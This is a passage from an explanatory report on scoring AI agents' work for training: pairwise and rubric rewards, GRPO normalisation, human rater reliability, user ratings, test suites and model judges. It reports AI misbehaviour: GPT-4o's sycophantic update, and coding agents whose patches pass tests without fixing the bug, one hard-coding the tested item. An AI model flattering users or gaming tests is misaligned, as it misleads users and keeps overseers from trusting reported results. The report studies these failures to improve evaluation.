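Pairwise comparison avoids estimating difficulty. A rater sees two pieces of work on the same task and picks the better one, so the task's difficulty and the rater's severity affect both sides equally. The Bradley–Terry model turns the results into scores:

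probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

The Bradley–Terry model is the Rasch formula with an opponent in place of a task. Elo ratings, devised for chess, use the same curve with different units and update after every comparison. An agent that wins 75% of its comparisons with another rates 1.10 higher on the Bradley–Terry scale, or about 191 Elo points higher.

The method still needs two pieces of work for each task, and enough shared opponents to connect all the agents. It also assumes that one number per agent is enough. Agents with different strengths can produce a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, and no set of scores can reproduce those results. A high rating also doesn't show that the work is usable, since the opponents may all be bad.

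Developers often train a reward model on pairwise preferences so that it can score single answers. In the Bradley–Terry version, training depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If every answer to one prompt scored five points higher, the scores would fit the preferences just as well. A score of 2.1 for a contract summary and 1.4 for an email therefore does not show that the summary is better work of its kind. These scores are better suited to comparing attempts within a task, where subtracting a group baseline removes the arbitrary offset, than to averaging across tasks.

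### A rubric for each task

A rubric sets a standard for one task, so a grader can score an attempt even if nobody else has tried that task. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to write a list of weighted criteria for each prompt before the model in training produces any answers. A second model marks each criterion as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0), and the weighted average is the rubric score. The second model also marks the whole answer out of ten, and that mark is divided by ten. If the prompt contains strict requirements, such as a word limit, small programs check them and calculate the fraction passed. The reward combines these scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

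Four models trained with this reward on 13,000 prompts improved by an average of 4.7 to 8.7 points across five benchmarks of writing and instruction-following. This is good evidence that the scores work as rewards, but it doesn't show that a 0.7 on one prompt is as good as a 0.7 on another. If the contract rubric gives half its weight to naming the parties and the ledger rubric gives all its weight to difficult reconciliations, the two scores have the same range but reflect different standards. Comparing them would require people who know both kinds of work, or agents that have done both.

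### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Weng and colleagues turned off the division by the group's standard deviation in the advantage formula. With graded scores, there is a good reason to do this, because the division can make noise in the scores count as much as real differences in quality. Suppose a model judge that marks to one decimal place gives four equally good summaries of a contract 3.4, 3.5, 3.5 and 3.6. Four summaries of another contract differ in quality and get 1, 3, 3 and 5. Dividing by the standard deviation would give both groups the same set of advantages.

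| Summaries | Marks | After subtracting the mean | After also dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 3.4, 3.5, 3.5, 3.6 | −0.1, 0, 0, +0.1 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| Really different | 1, 3, 3, 5 | −2, 0, 0, +2 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |

After the division, training treats a meaningless difference of 0.2 the same as a real difference of 4. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two attempts, the division preserves only which one scored higher.

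*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) gives the general form, in which each score is true quality plus noise, with variances Var(f) and τ². Dividing by the group's standard deviation scales the score differences by roughly 1/√(Var(f) + τ²), so every group contributes a variance of about one. When the attempts are equally good, Var(f) is zero and all of that variance is noise. Without the division, the noise remains but is not scaled up, so a group of near-ties has only a small effect.

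The paper tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a Bradley–Terry-style reward model. Dropping the division raised the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following, from 57.0% to 61.2%, and its creative-writing score on another benchmark from 61.1 to 68.1. A model judge scored both benchmarks, so the results don't measure quality directly. The division made little difference on mathematics problems with pass/fail scores.

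With pass/fail scores, dividing by the group's standard deviation, s, mainly changes how much each task counts. Bay and Yearick prove that the update from a group is then s times the difference between the average direction of its successes and that of its failures. Without the division, the multiplier is s². For 16 attempts, s is 0.50 when half succeed and 0.24 when only one does. A group with one success therefore has 48% of the weight of an evenly split group with the division, but only 23% without it. On the 215,608 mathematics problems, very easy and very hard problems supply 24.7% of the total training signal with the division and 13.9% without it.

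When only one attempt in a group succeeds, it receives all of the group's positive advantage. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates this advantage as 3.87, compared with 1 for each success when half the attempts succeed, and warns that part of it can reward passes that did not come from sound reasoning.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls the extra weight a difficulty bias and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO also removes a division by answer length, which favoured short correct answers and long wrong ones. The leave-one-out baseline compares each attempt with the average of the others. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that the resulting score differs from Dr. GRPO's only by a constant factor. Another variant, DAPO, keeps the division by the standard deviation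 but discards groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and samples more tasks to replace them.

The usual proof that the average update is unbiased also doesn't apply when scores are divided by the group's standard deviation, because each attempt's own score helps determine that standard deviation (*Cord*, 2026). But a developer may want the division because it changes how much each task counts. In large groups, it makes an improvement in the success rate count about 2.3 times as much on a task the agent solves 5% of the time as on one it solves half the time. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, training with the division improved performance on the hardest tasks, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

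Experiments with pass/fail scores have given mixed results. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, found that dropping the division made training more stable when nearly all the scores in a group were the same, and otherwise changed little. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) found no clear advantage either way. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), which used arithmetic puzzles, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 85% accuracy without the division and 60% with it, but a 3-billion-parameter model reached 84% without it and 86% with it. The case for dropping the division is much stronger for graded scores from a noisy judge.

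### Which tasks dominate mixed training

Without the division, the units of a score affect how much its task counts in training, regardless of what matters to the company. Suppose the company trains one agent on both ledgers and bug fixes. Four attempts at the ledger match 91%, 93%, 93% and 95% of the entries, and two of four bug fixes pass. If the ledger score runs from 0 to 100, its best attempt gets an advantage of +2, while a successful bug fix gets +0.5. Matching two more entries in a hundred then counts four times as much as fixing the bug. If the developers rescale the ledger score to run from 0 to 1, its best attempt gets +0.02, and the bug fix counts 25 times as much as the ledger improvement.

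Dividing by each group's standard deviation removes the units but enlarges the noise when the scores in a group are nearly equal. As a compromise, *AgentRL* (2025) uses one standard deviation for each kind of task, computed over all of that task's advantages in a training batch. It trained single models on five kinds of task: a text-based household game, databases, knowledge graphs, operating-system commands and online shopping. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on all five averaged 67.7%, about the same as five specialist models on their own tasks (67.2%).

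In a separate test, removing the scaling lowered the average from 65.0% to 59.4%. The published results don't make clear whether that run also lacked a second technique. Removing that technique had already lowered the average to 60.7%, so if the run lacked both, the scaling accounts for only 1.3 points.

Tasks can influence training unequally even when their advantages are equal. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained models on programming, arithmetic puzzles, mathematics and financial questions. They sampled the four tasks equally often and used the standard formula, including the division, but the squared size of the gradient was still up to 15 times as large for programming as for mathematics. In a second, all-mathematics mixture, the squared gradients for basic arithmetic were up to 33 times as large as those for the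 other tasks, which in effect gave arithmetic a learning rate up to 5.7 times as high.

The large gradients didn't mean there was more to learn. Programming had some of the smallest gains in its mixture, and arithmetic improved little after early training. When Wu and colleagues sampled tasks in proportion to their gradients, the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 62.0% to 60.5% on the first mixture and from 69.7% to 66.0% on the second. Neither the size of the advantages nor the length of the answers explained the differences in gradients between tasks. A gradient also depends on how strongly the model's parameters affect the probability of the attempt, and scaling the scores doesn't change that effect.

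Unanimous groups also distort the mixture. If 60% of one task's groups are unanimous and so produce no update, compared with 20% of another's, sampling both tasks equally gives the second twice as many useful groups. Discarding the unanimous groups and sampling replacements from the whole mixture keeps the imbalance. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) corrects for it by oversampling each task according to how often its groups are unanimous, and by continuing to sample until the useful groups match the intended mix.

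They also adjust the intended mix during training, giving more weight to tasks with low scores or slow progress. Simply favouring the lowest-scoring task did not work, because nearly all the weight went to one task at a time and the others stalled. Across mixtures of three and nine reasoning tasks, the full method improved accuracy on the worst task by 16 to 28 percentage points over standard training and by 6 over DAPO. With a larger model trained on mathematics, science questions and visual-pattern puzzles written as text, the improvement over DAPO was 12.6 points. In the nine-task mixture, the settings that helped the worst task most also lowered average accuracy.

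In these experiments, a program could check the answers to every task, so the developers could compare accuracy directly to find the weakest task. But the company has a 3.5 from the lawyer for contract summaries and a 93% match for the ledger. Before it can give the agent more training on its weakest kind of work, someone has to decide what contract summary score is as good as a 93% ledger match.

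## How human raters score agents' work

Before the company can compare the lawyer's 3.5 with the 93% for the ledger, it needs to know what determined the 3.5. The score depends partly on the quality of the summaries and partly on what the lawyer looked at, how long she spent, the scale she had to use and her marking habits.

The mistakes a rater can find depend on what she sees. If the lawyer reads only the summary, she can judge whether it is clear and sounds plausible. She also needs the contract to notice a missing termination clause, and the record of the agent's steps to find out whether it guessed at something. Reading all of this takes time. In *MKA*, a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), three experts inspected each finished piece of work along with its source files and gave a written reason for every pass or fail.

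The rating scale affects who sets the standard. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rater decides what a 4 means. With a pass/fail criterion, whoever wrote the criterion makes much of that decision. Experts who pick the better of two pieces of work, as in the occupational benchmark GDPval, don't need to set a standard.

Raters also introduce their own errors, which affect training in different ways. A rater's severity cancels out in the group baseline if that rater scores every attempt. But suppose two lawyers each score two of four equally good summaries, and the lenient one gives 4s while the severe one gives 3s. The advantages are then +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the agent is rewarded or penalized only for which lawyer read each summary.

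The baseline does not remove the halo effect, in which one impression influences a rater's scores on every criterion. If an elegant layout also raises a summary's accuracy score, training reinforces the layout twice. Raters' standards can also drift over time. A lawyer who expects more as an agent's summaries improve may keep giving them 3.5. A rater without the relevant expertise relies on what she can judge. An office manager would mostly mark the same summaries on style, so an agent could learn to satisfy her without getting the contract right.

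### How far two supervisors agree

Psychologists have studied these errors in ratings of employees for about a century. They usually measure interrater reliability, the correlation between the marks that two supervisors give the same employees. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, pooled earlier studies and found an average of 0.52 for overall job performance. This means that only about half of the variation in one supervisor's marks would persist if another supervisor rated the same employees.

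Supervisors agree with their own earlier ratings much more than with each other's. When the same person rated the same employees again, the correlation was about 0.81. Much of the disagreement between supervisors therefore comes from stable opinions that other supervisors don't share.

The figure of 0.52 is probably too low. One large study supplied about three quarters of the people it is based on. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) covers 132 samples, uses a method that keeps large studies from dominating, and estimates reliability at 0.65. The estimate is 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other employees, and the paper advises against using one average for all jobs. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, also got 0.65 when they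 compared only raters who both directly supervised the employee. Reliability was 0.60 for ratings that companies used in practice and 0.67 for ratings made only for research.

Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, estimated how much of a rating reflects the rater. They used two data sets, covering 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Each manager rated their own performance on three aspects, and two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated the manager on the same three.

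| Source of variance in ratings | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| The individual rater's tendencies | 62% | 53% |
| The manager's performance, general and specific | 21% | 25% |
| Random error | 11% | 18% |

The small remainder reflects the rater's position, since bosses and subordinates see a manager differently. The rater's share is whatever raises or lowers all of one rater's marks for a manager together without affecting other raters' marks. It can include severity and halo, which are hard to tell apart when a rater marks only one person.

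Some of that share may be real information, because two bosses may see different parts of a manager's work and both be right. *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability* (2022) reports that counting even a moderate part of the rater variance as real performance would bring reliability much closer to the accepted standards. This defence is weaker for agents, because two raters can read the same contract, summary and record of steps. But supervisors have to work with the people they rate and may have reasons to be kind, which matters less with software. The figures for employees are therefore a reason to be cautious about human ratings, but they can't be used to estimate how reliably people rate agents.

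### One agent, two reviewers

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, followed the ratings of one working agent for five months. The agent, Zara, conducts live video job interviews for micro1, a firm that recruits professionals for AI training and other remote work. The working paper is preliminary and covers only micro1, where Esposito is chief economist, according to the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government's profile *Professor Mark Esposito*.

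Reviewers watched 2,611 recordings of real interviews in 14 batches, roughly one a fortnight, and filled in a checklist with nine parts. These included the structure of the conversation, the agent's delays and frozen video. The average share of items passed across the nine parts gave an overall index. The reviewers also gave an overall impression from 1 to 10 and flagged critical failures, such as a session that dropped out. Reviewer A scored every batch and worked alone until 21 May, when reviewer B joined and took roughly half of each batch. (A third reviewer scored 47 recordings from one batch.)

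B's index scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below A's in the same batches. A recording's batch explained only 1.4% of the variance in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%. The 1.4% is low partly because every recording shows the same agent, which changed only a little between fortnights. The roughly 15 points added by reviewer reflect only differences in the reviewers' average severity. They are not comparable with the 53–62% that Scullen and colleagues found, because any halo within single interviews remains in the unexplained variance.

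Raters A and B scored different interviews in each batch, so the gap between their averages measures a difference in severity only if neither got the harder interviews. B's average was lower in all nine batches they shared, by 0.53 to 0.90, which at least rules out chance as the explanation.

B was harsher than A on only some judgments. He flagged critical failures less often than A, by 2.2 percentage points within the same batches. On the checklist, he was 1.40 standard deviations harsher about delays but only 0.13 harsher about the structure of the conversation, and the two agreed about freezes. Raters have to decide how long a pause is too long, whereas a video either froze or didn't. A single correction for B's severity would therefore be wrong for most parts of the checklist.

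The change of reviewers hid an improvement in the agent. Zhang and Esposito treat the average score of a batch as a sum:

batch average = agent's level + Σ (reviewer's share of the batch × reviewer's severity) + noise

On 10 August, B scored 112 of the 260 recordings, or 43%. His severity lowered that batch's average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34 standard deviations. The agent's level had risen by 0.48 since 9 May, when A was still working alone, but the raw average had risen by only 0.13. Over the whole period, the corrected scores rose by 0.102 standard deviations a month and the raw scores by only 0.002, so the raw averages alone would have suggested that the agent wasn't improving.

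The correction is possible because the reviewers overlapped. Within a batch, A and B scored the agent over the same period, so the difference between their averages reflects the reviewers. A's scores across batches show how the agent changed, and they alone give a similar trend of 0.124 a month. If A had left when B arrived, nobody could have told a harsher reviewer from a worse agent. Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two raters, keeping at least one rater on every batch, and estimating severity within batches before reporting any trend.

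Overlap doesn't reveal a drift that both reviewers share. If A and B had both become more lenient over the summer, the corrected scores would have risen without any change in the agent. The candidates also changed, as referrals supplied 79% of applicants to jobs posted in April but 44% in August. Zhang and Esposito therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on the reviewers. Complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to complaints about technical problems, which supports the direction of the trend but not its size. The number of interview complaints did not fall, but it did not keep pace with technical complaints or with the number of interviews, which roughly doubled.

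The index would also have made a poor reward on its own. Around a large software update on 12 April, it rose by 0.20 standard deviations while the rate of critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points. A fault in the recording system may account for some of those failures, and each comparison rests on only four batches. But if the failures were real, a developer who rewarded the index would have reinforced a change that made critical failures more common.

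The checklist missed another problem in unreleased versions of the agent. The average overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while the index barely moved (from 0.02 to −0.11). Almost all of these scores came from one reviewer, so a change of reviewers cannot explain the fall. An overall impression can bias the other marks (the halo effect), but here it was the only mark that reflected the problem.

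Most checklist marks were also close to the maximum. In the typical part, more than 90% of recordings got full marks. Scores like these are fine for spotting faults in a running product, but in group-baseline training, every recording in many groups would get the same score, and those groups would produce no update.

### How long a rating stays current

Even a fair rating describes the agent as it was when it did the work. Zhang and Esposito estimated how quickly the evidence from one batch goes out of date if the firm makes no further updates:

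uncertainty after h weeks = √(P + q × h)

Here P is the variance that remains after the latest batch, and q is the variance added each week by changes that the firm's records don't explain. The estimated standard deviation of a week's change is 0.086, so q is about 0.0074. Their forecasts imply that P is about 0.003. After five weeks without ratings, the uncertainty is √(0.003 + 0.037), or 0.20 standard deviations. That is as large as the change around the April update, so the firm could no longer tell whether its agent had changed by that much.

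The estimate of five weeks is very rough, with a 95% interval of 1 to 21 weeks. The formula also assumes that the index moves gradually, but it moved mostly in steps. One step came in late May, and no software release explains it. When Zhang and Esposito excluded both that step and the known updates, they could not detect any further drift. The cause might have been an unrecorded change, an unannounced update by the supplier of the underlying model, or different candidates. A firm therefore can't rely on its log of software releases to decide when to rate again.

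Ratings also take time to arrive. Reviewers typically took about a week after the interviews to finish half of a batch. That is quick enough for a product that changed three times in five months, but too slow for a training run that updates the policy every day, because the policy would have changed before the ratings arrived.

### Expert disagreement and narrow criteria

Graders with relevant expertise can still disagree. *SteuerLLM* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on German university tax law exams. It split each reference solution into legal statements, each worth a certain number of points, and gave partial credit for incomplete answers. Three graders with a background in tax law independently marked the models' answers on 20 of these statements. All three gave the same mark on only 3, and the intraclass correlation, which here estimates the reliability of a single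 grader, was 0.367. Two graders agreed moderately with each other, but the third agreed only weakly with either. Twenty statements are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is hard to reconcile with high agreement.

Averaging over more graders helps if their errors are independent. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over n raters, where r is the reliability of one:

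reliability of the average = n × r / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

| Reliability of one rater | Two raters | Three raters | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.367 (German tax law) | 0.54 | 0.63 | 7 |
| 0.52 (supervisors, 1996 estimate) | 0.68 | 0.76 | 4 |
| 0.65 (supervisors, recent estimates) | 0.79 | 0.85 | 3 |

Seven tax lawyers for every attempt would be far too expensive for most training, and they could still share a bias.

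Changing what raters are asked can improve reliability more than adding raters. In the *MKA* study, any two experts agreed on 99.8% of pass/fail verdicts, compared with about 58% expected by chance. The criteria stated what the work had to contain, such as a computed value within a given tolerance or a required field. The study covered one piece of work for each of 50 tasks. It included only the more important criteria, so it provides little evidence about agreement on minor formatting.

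The tax criteria were also narrow, each concerning a single legal statement, so narrowness alone doesn't explain the difference. The tax graders had to decide how much credit an incomplete statement deserved, and Wind and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to those cases. The experts in *MKA* only had to check whether something was there and correct. Zara's reviewers show the same pattern, agreeing about freezes but not about delays.

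For the contract summary, "covers the important risks, 1 to 5" could become "states that either party may terminate with 90 days' notice", pass or fail. Two lawyers would probably agree on whether a summary passes, and the office manager might agree with them. But someone has to know beforehand that the notice period matters. In *MKA*, an expert spent three to eight hours on each task, collecting the files, solving the task and writing an average of 71 criteria. The expert judgement now goes into writing the rubric instead of scoring the work, and it may be only one person's. Other lawyers could agree on every verdict and still think the rubric left out the most important risk.

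### Ratings by users

Paid reviewers are expensive. Reviewer pay for Zara was $7,806 a month, or roughly $13 per recording if pre-release versions are included. Users' reactions cost almost nothing and come from people who wanted the work done. Reactions can be explicit, such as a thumbs-up or a complaint, or implicit, such as when a programmer accepts, edits or later reverses a change. In a 2026 example, Cursor trained its coding agent using users' everyday reactions as rewards.

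The people who react are not a random sample. Zhang and Esposito write the number of complaints as:

complaints = share of affected users who complain × number of sessions × failure rate + noise

Fewer complaints can mean fewer failures or less willingness to complain. Zara's interviews produced an average of 46 complaints a day. At 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week, that is at most about one complaint per hundred interviews. Over much the same period, the corrected rate of critical failures ranged from 2.5% to 6.3%. Even if every complaint concerned a critical failure, most critical failures produced no complaint, and a developer who counted every interview without a complaint as a success would have rewarded them.

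Different reactions reward different things. A thumbs-up rewards work that pleases the user on first reading. A director may approve a short summary that makes a contract look safe, long before anyone discovers that it left out a penalty clause. Similarly, a programmer may accept code that looks right without running it. Edits show what someone chose to fix, but an unedited summary may be excellent or unread. Reversals can come late enough to reflect whether the code worked, but they can also happen because the company changed its plans. A late reversal may be hard to trace to a particular action by the agent.

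Users rarely see several attempts at the same task, so there is usually no group baseline. If a user has rated enough work, a developer can subtract that user's average rating instead, but this doesn't correct for what the user failed to notice.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it still considered the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy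 in check, and that users' ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

The account does not isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings, because the update combined several changes, including to the use of memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The case shows more clearly that such an error is hard to catch with more of the same evidence. Before the release, OpenAI had given the new version to a small group of users, and they seemed to like it. But if users favour agreeable answers when they rate them, they are likely to favour them in a trial as well. None of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update because users had reacted well.

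## How automated checks and model judges score agents' work

Training can require scores for thousands of attempts a day, far more than the company's lawyer could read. Automated scoring is faster and cheaper. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026), three language models graded transcripts of students' oral exams for less than a dollar per exam. By comparison, reviewers cost roughly $13 for each recording of Zara's interviews. The main kinds of automated score differ in what they compare the work with.

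| Score | What goes in | Comparison | Usual error | Use at the small company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | The agent's answer and an answer key | Answer against key | Rejects right answers in an unexpected form | Ledger entries, single facts from a contract |
| Tests | The changed program and a set of tests | The program's behaviour against the behaviour the tests expect | Accepts incomplete fixes | Bug fix |
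| Model judge | The task, the work and sometimes a reference answer | The work against the reference, or against the judge's own idea of a good answer | Accepts plausible but wrong work | Contract summary |
| Rubric applied by a model | The task, the work and a list of criteria | The work against each criterion in turn | Gives credit for criteria that the work doesn't meet | Contract summary |

### Answer matching

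An answer checker extracts the final answer from the agent's output, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the answer key. Developers have to write rules for the different ways of expressing the same answer, and they inevitably miss some. For example, a checker may mark "180 minutes" wrong when the key says "3 hours".

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on answers to questions from four mathematics collections. They used GPT-4o to label which answers matched the key, and its labels agreed closely with people's on a sample of 1,000. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right. But the checkers accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, 78% in one of the harder collections, and less than 60% on general science questions. They also rejected more of the right answers from stronger models, which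 can solve problems whose answers are harder to compare by rule.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 38.5% of the 226,000 mathematics answers a checker had rejected were right. The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and notation. This error rate looks much worse, but it isn't the false-negative rate, which is the share of right answers that the checker rejects. Xu and colleagues had collected about a million answers. If nearly all the others were right and the checker accepted them, the 87,000 mistaken rejections were only about 10% of the right answers.

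Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use this relationship to estimate the false-negative rate with little compute. They have a small model recheck a random sample of the rejected answers. Suppose the checker accepts 600 of 1,000 answers and the small model overturns a quarter of the rejections it sees. The checker has then rejected about 100 of 700 right answers, or 14%. The estimate assumes that every accepted answer is right and that the small model makes no mistakes.

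A checker's setup also affects which answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of answers, all mathematically identical to the key. One of the checkers accepted answers that were off by one whenever the key was 10,000 or more, so it would have accepted a ledger total of 12,001 when the correct total was 12,000. The key can also be wrong. In another study they cite, 62% of sampled database-query tasks had annotation errors. If the bookkeeper's own ledger contains a mistake, the script marks down an agent that gets the entry right and rewards one that repeats the mistake.

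Developers can reduce false negatives by having a model recheck only the answers that the rules rejected. When Huang and colleagues did this, the share of correct answers accepted rose by about three percentage points, and over 98% of accepted answers were still correct. This combination would not help much with a whole contract summary, because good summaries can differ greatly in wording and content.

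### Running tests

A test suite runs the repaired order software on chosen inputs and compares the results with what the test's author expected. A fix that fails only on untested inputs still passes. Gupta and Joshi report that an 80-fold expansion of the tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, lowered models' measured success by as much as 28.9%. But stricter tests can also reject correct programs. For MBPP, a similar set, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended set rejected, and inspection found that only about half of these were wrong.

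Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, checked fixes that developers had kept because they passed their tests and then used to train a coding agent. For each of 873 fixes that differed from the reference fix, a program ran both versions on the same inputs. In 19.4% of cases, the results differed in a situation that the bug report described. Some of these differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of a list. A model reviewed the differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 fixes to be wrong. When a second model reviewed the same evidence, both models judged 6.4% of the fixes to be wrong, and at least one model judged 10.5% to be wrong. No person checked the verdicts. One of the wrong fixes contained a special rule for the exact item that the test looked up.

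Those fixes came from ordinary attempts at the tasks. Rajan also asked models to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference fix 22.4% of the time, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one 57.8% of the time. The figures were 8.2% and 21.8% when counting only differences in situations that the bug report described. These rates depend on the model searching for such patches as well as on the tests.

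Having a model write more tests can replace false positives with false negatives. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote tests to block the wrong patches, 61.9% of its tests failed on the reference fix. Running each new test on the reference fix filters these out. Rajan then asked a model judge whether each remaining test would block the wrong patch. Rajan could check 42 of the approved tests by running them, and 16 of those did not block it. A test that accepts the reference fix can still reject other correct fixes, for instance by requiring a particular error message that was not in the bug report.

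Tests in established benchmarks have this fault too. Rajan reports that OpenAI audited 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. The share is probably lower across all 500 tasks, because tests that reject correct solutions tend to make a task look hard. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the flawed ones would make up about 16% of the benchmark. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, were broken. OpenAI conducted both audits, and its own models are scored on these benchmarks.

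The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks for a second version, which took engineers 404 hours. Rajan sampled 100 tasks from the new version and found that a model could still get a wrong patch past the tests in 23 of them.

### Asking a model to judge

A model judge can read the contract, the instruction and the summary and return a verdict or a score. Developers may also give it a reference answer, the record of the agent's steps or the results of running the work. Without these, it relies more on whether the work looks plausible.

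Gupta and Joshi collected error rates for several kinds of scorer, each measured on a fixed set of outputs:

| Scorer | Material | Wrong work accepted | Right work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 problems | 0% | 10.4% |
| Model judge | MATH-500 problems | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Right answers and deliberately corrupted ones | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Weak model judge with rubrics | Medical answers | 10.3% | 6.8% |
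| Weak model judge with rubrics | Science answers | 19.8% | 4.4% |

On MATH-500, the model judge accepted a third of the wrong answers and rejected more right answers than the rules did. Most judges lean towards accepting answers, but the reward model in the table does not.

A judge's false positives do more harm when the agent succeeds less often. If the MATH-500 judge scores an agent that gets 90% of its tasks right, about 4% of the work the judge accepts will be wrong. If the agent gets only 30% right, that share rises to 48%, even though the judge's error rates are the same. A lenient judge's approval is therefore least reliable on hard tasks, where the agent has the most to learn.

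The error rates also change with the task and the agent. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that, working without reference answers, rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. As the models writing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers the judge caught fell from 68% to 17%, perhaps because stronger models' mistakes are less obvious.

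### Wrong verdicts and wrong rubrics

With a rubric, the judge makes many narrow decisions instead of one broad one. The total score can be wrong because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the criteria are wrong or incomplete.

Suppose a rubric for contract summaries gives equal weight to the parties, the duration, the price and the notice period. One summary states all four but omits a ruinous penalty clause. Another includes the penalty clause and every rubric item except the price. A judge that applies the rubric correctly gives the first summary 100% and the second 75%, although a lawyer would much prefer the second. A careless judge might overlook the missing price and give both 100%. A more accurate judge would catch that omission and therefore rank the worse summary higher.

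Judges' accuracy on hard criteria varies greatly. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 18 judges marked the harder half of a set of disputed criteria. Their accuracy ranged from 56% to 85%, on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

Faults in the criteria have a separate effect. In another study, models trained with rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, compared with 35.9 for models trained with rubrics based on one. In a third study, a model was trained with a strong judge that made few mistakes in applying the criteria, but judges that did not use the rubric still preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts.

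A better judge also cannot correct a verdict without the necessary evidence. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, had seven models write complete projects, from downloading data to writing a short paper. The same models graded the projects on a 26-item rubric, using each project's files and a report of what happened when a program ran them. One item asked for a statement of which AI tools the author had used. All 21 final projects by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named Anthropic's models and none named DeepSeek's, yet they received full marks for that item from graders who could not tell from the files which model had written them.

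Alexander also planted seven faults, one at a time, in a project that had scored well. Only the use of simulated data, which the rubric explicitly says must get a zero, lowered the marks substantially. This was a single project, but it suggests that graders may miss even serious faults unless the rubric has a criterion for them.

### How much depends on the judge

Each grader in Alexander's experiment marked the same final projects three times. The three marks differed by almost 4 percentage points on average and were identical for only 12% of projects. Writers could revise their projects twice, and 51% of the score changes after the second revision were smaller than the grader's own variation. A developer who saw a project's score rise from 84% to 86% would have little reason to think the project had improved.

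The differences between graders were larger. On the same projects, the strictest grader gave an average of 55% and the most lenient gave 78%, but six of the seven largely agreed on the order, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. As with human raters, the group baseline removes a steady difference in severity, but it doesn't remove the 4 points of random variation, which can matter because attempts by the same agent are often close in quality. Extreme leniency is also a problem because it produces ties. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave full marks to 51% of the projects it graded.

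Discussion between judges reduces differences in severity but doesn't remove them. In one group of 36 students examined by Ipeirotis and Rizakos, Gemini's marks averaged 16.3 out of 20 and Claude's averaged 13.0. After each model had read the others' scores and reasons, the gap shrank to about 1.1 points, and the share of criteria on which all three models agreed exactly rose from 29% to 74%. The later agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the models were no longer scoring independently.

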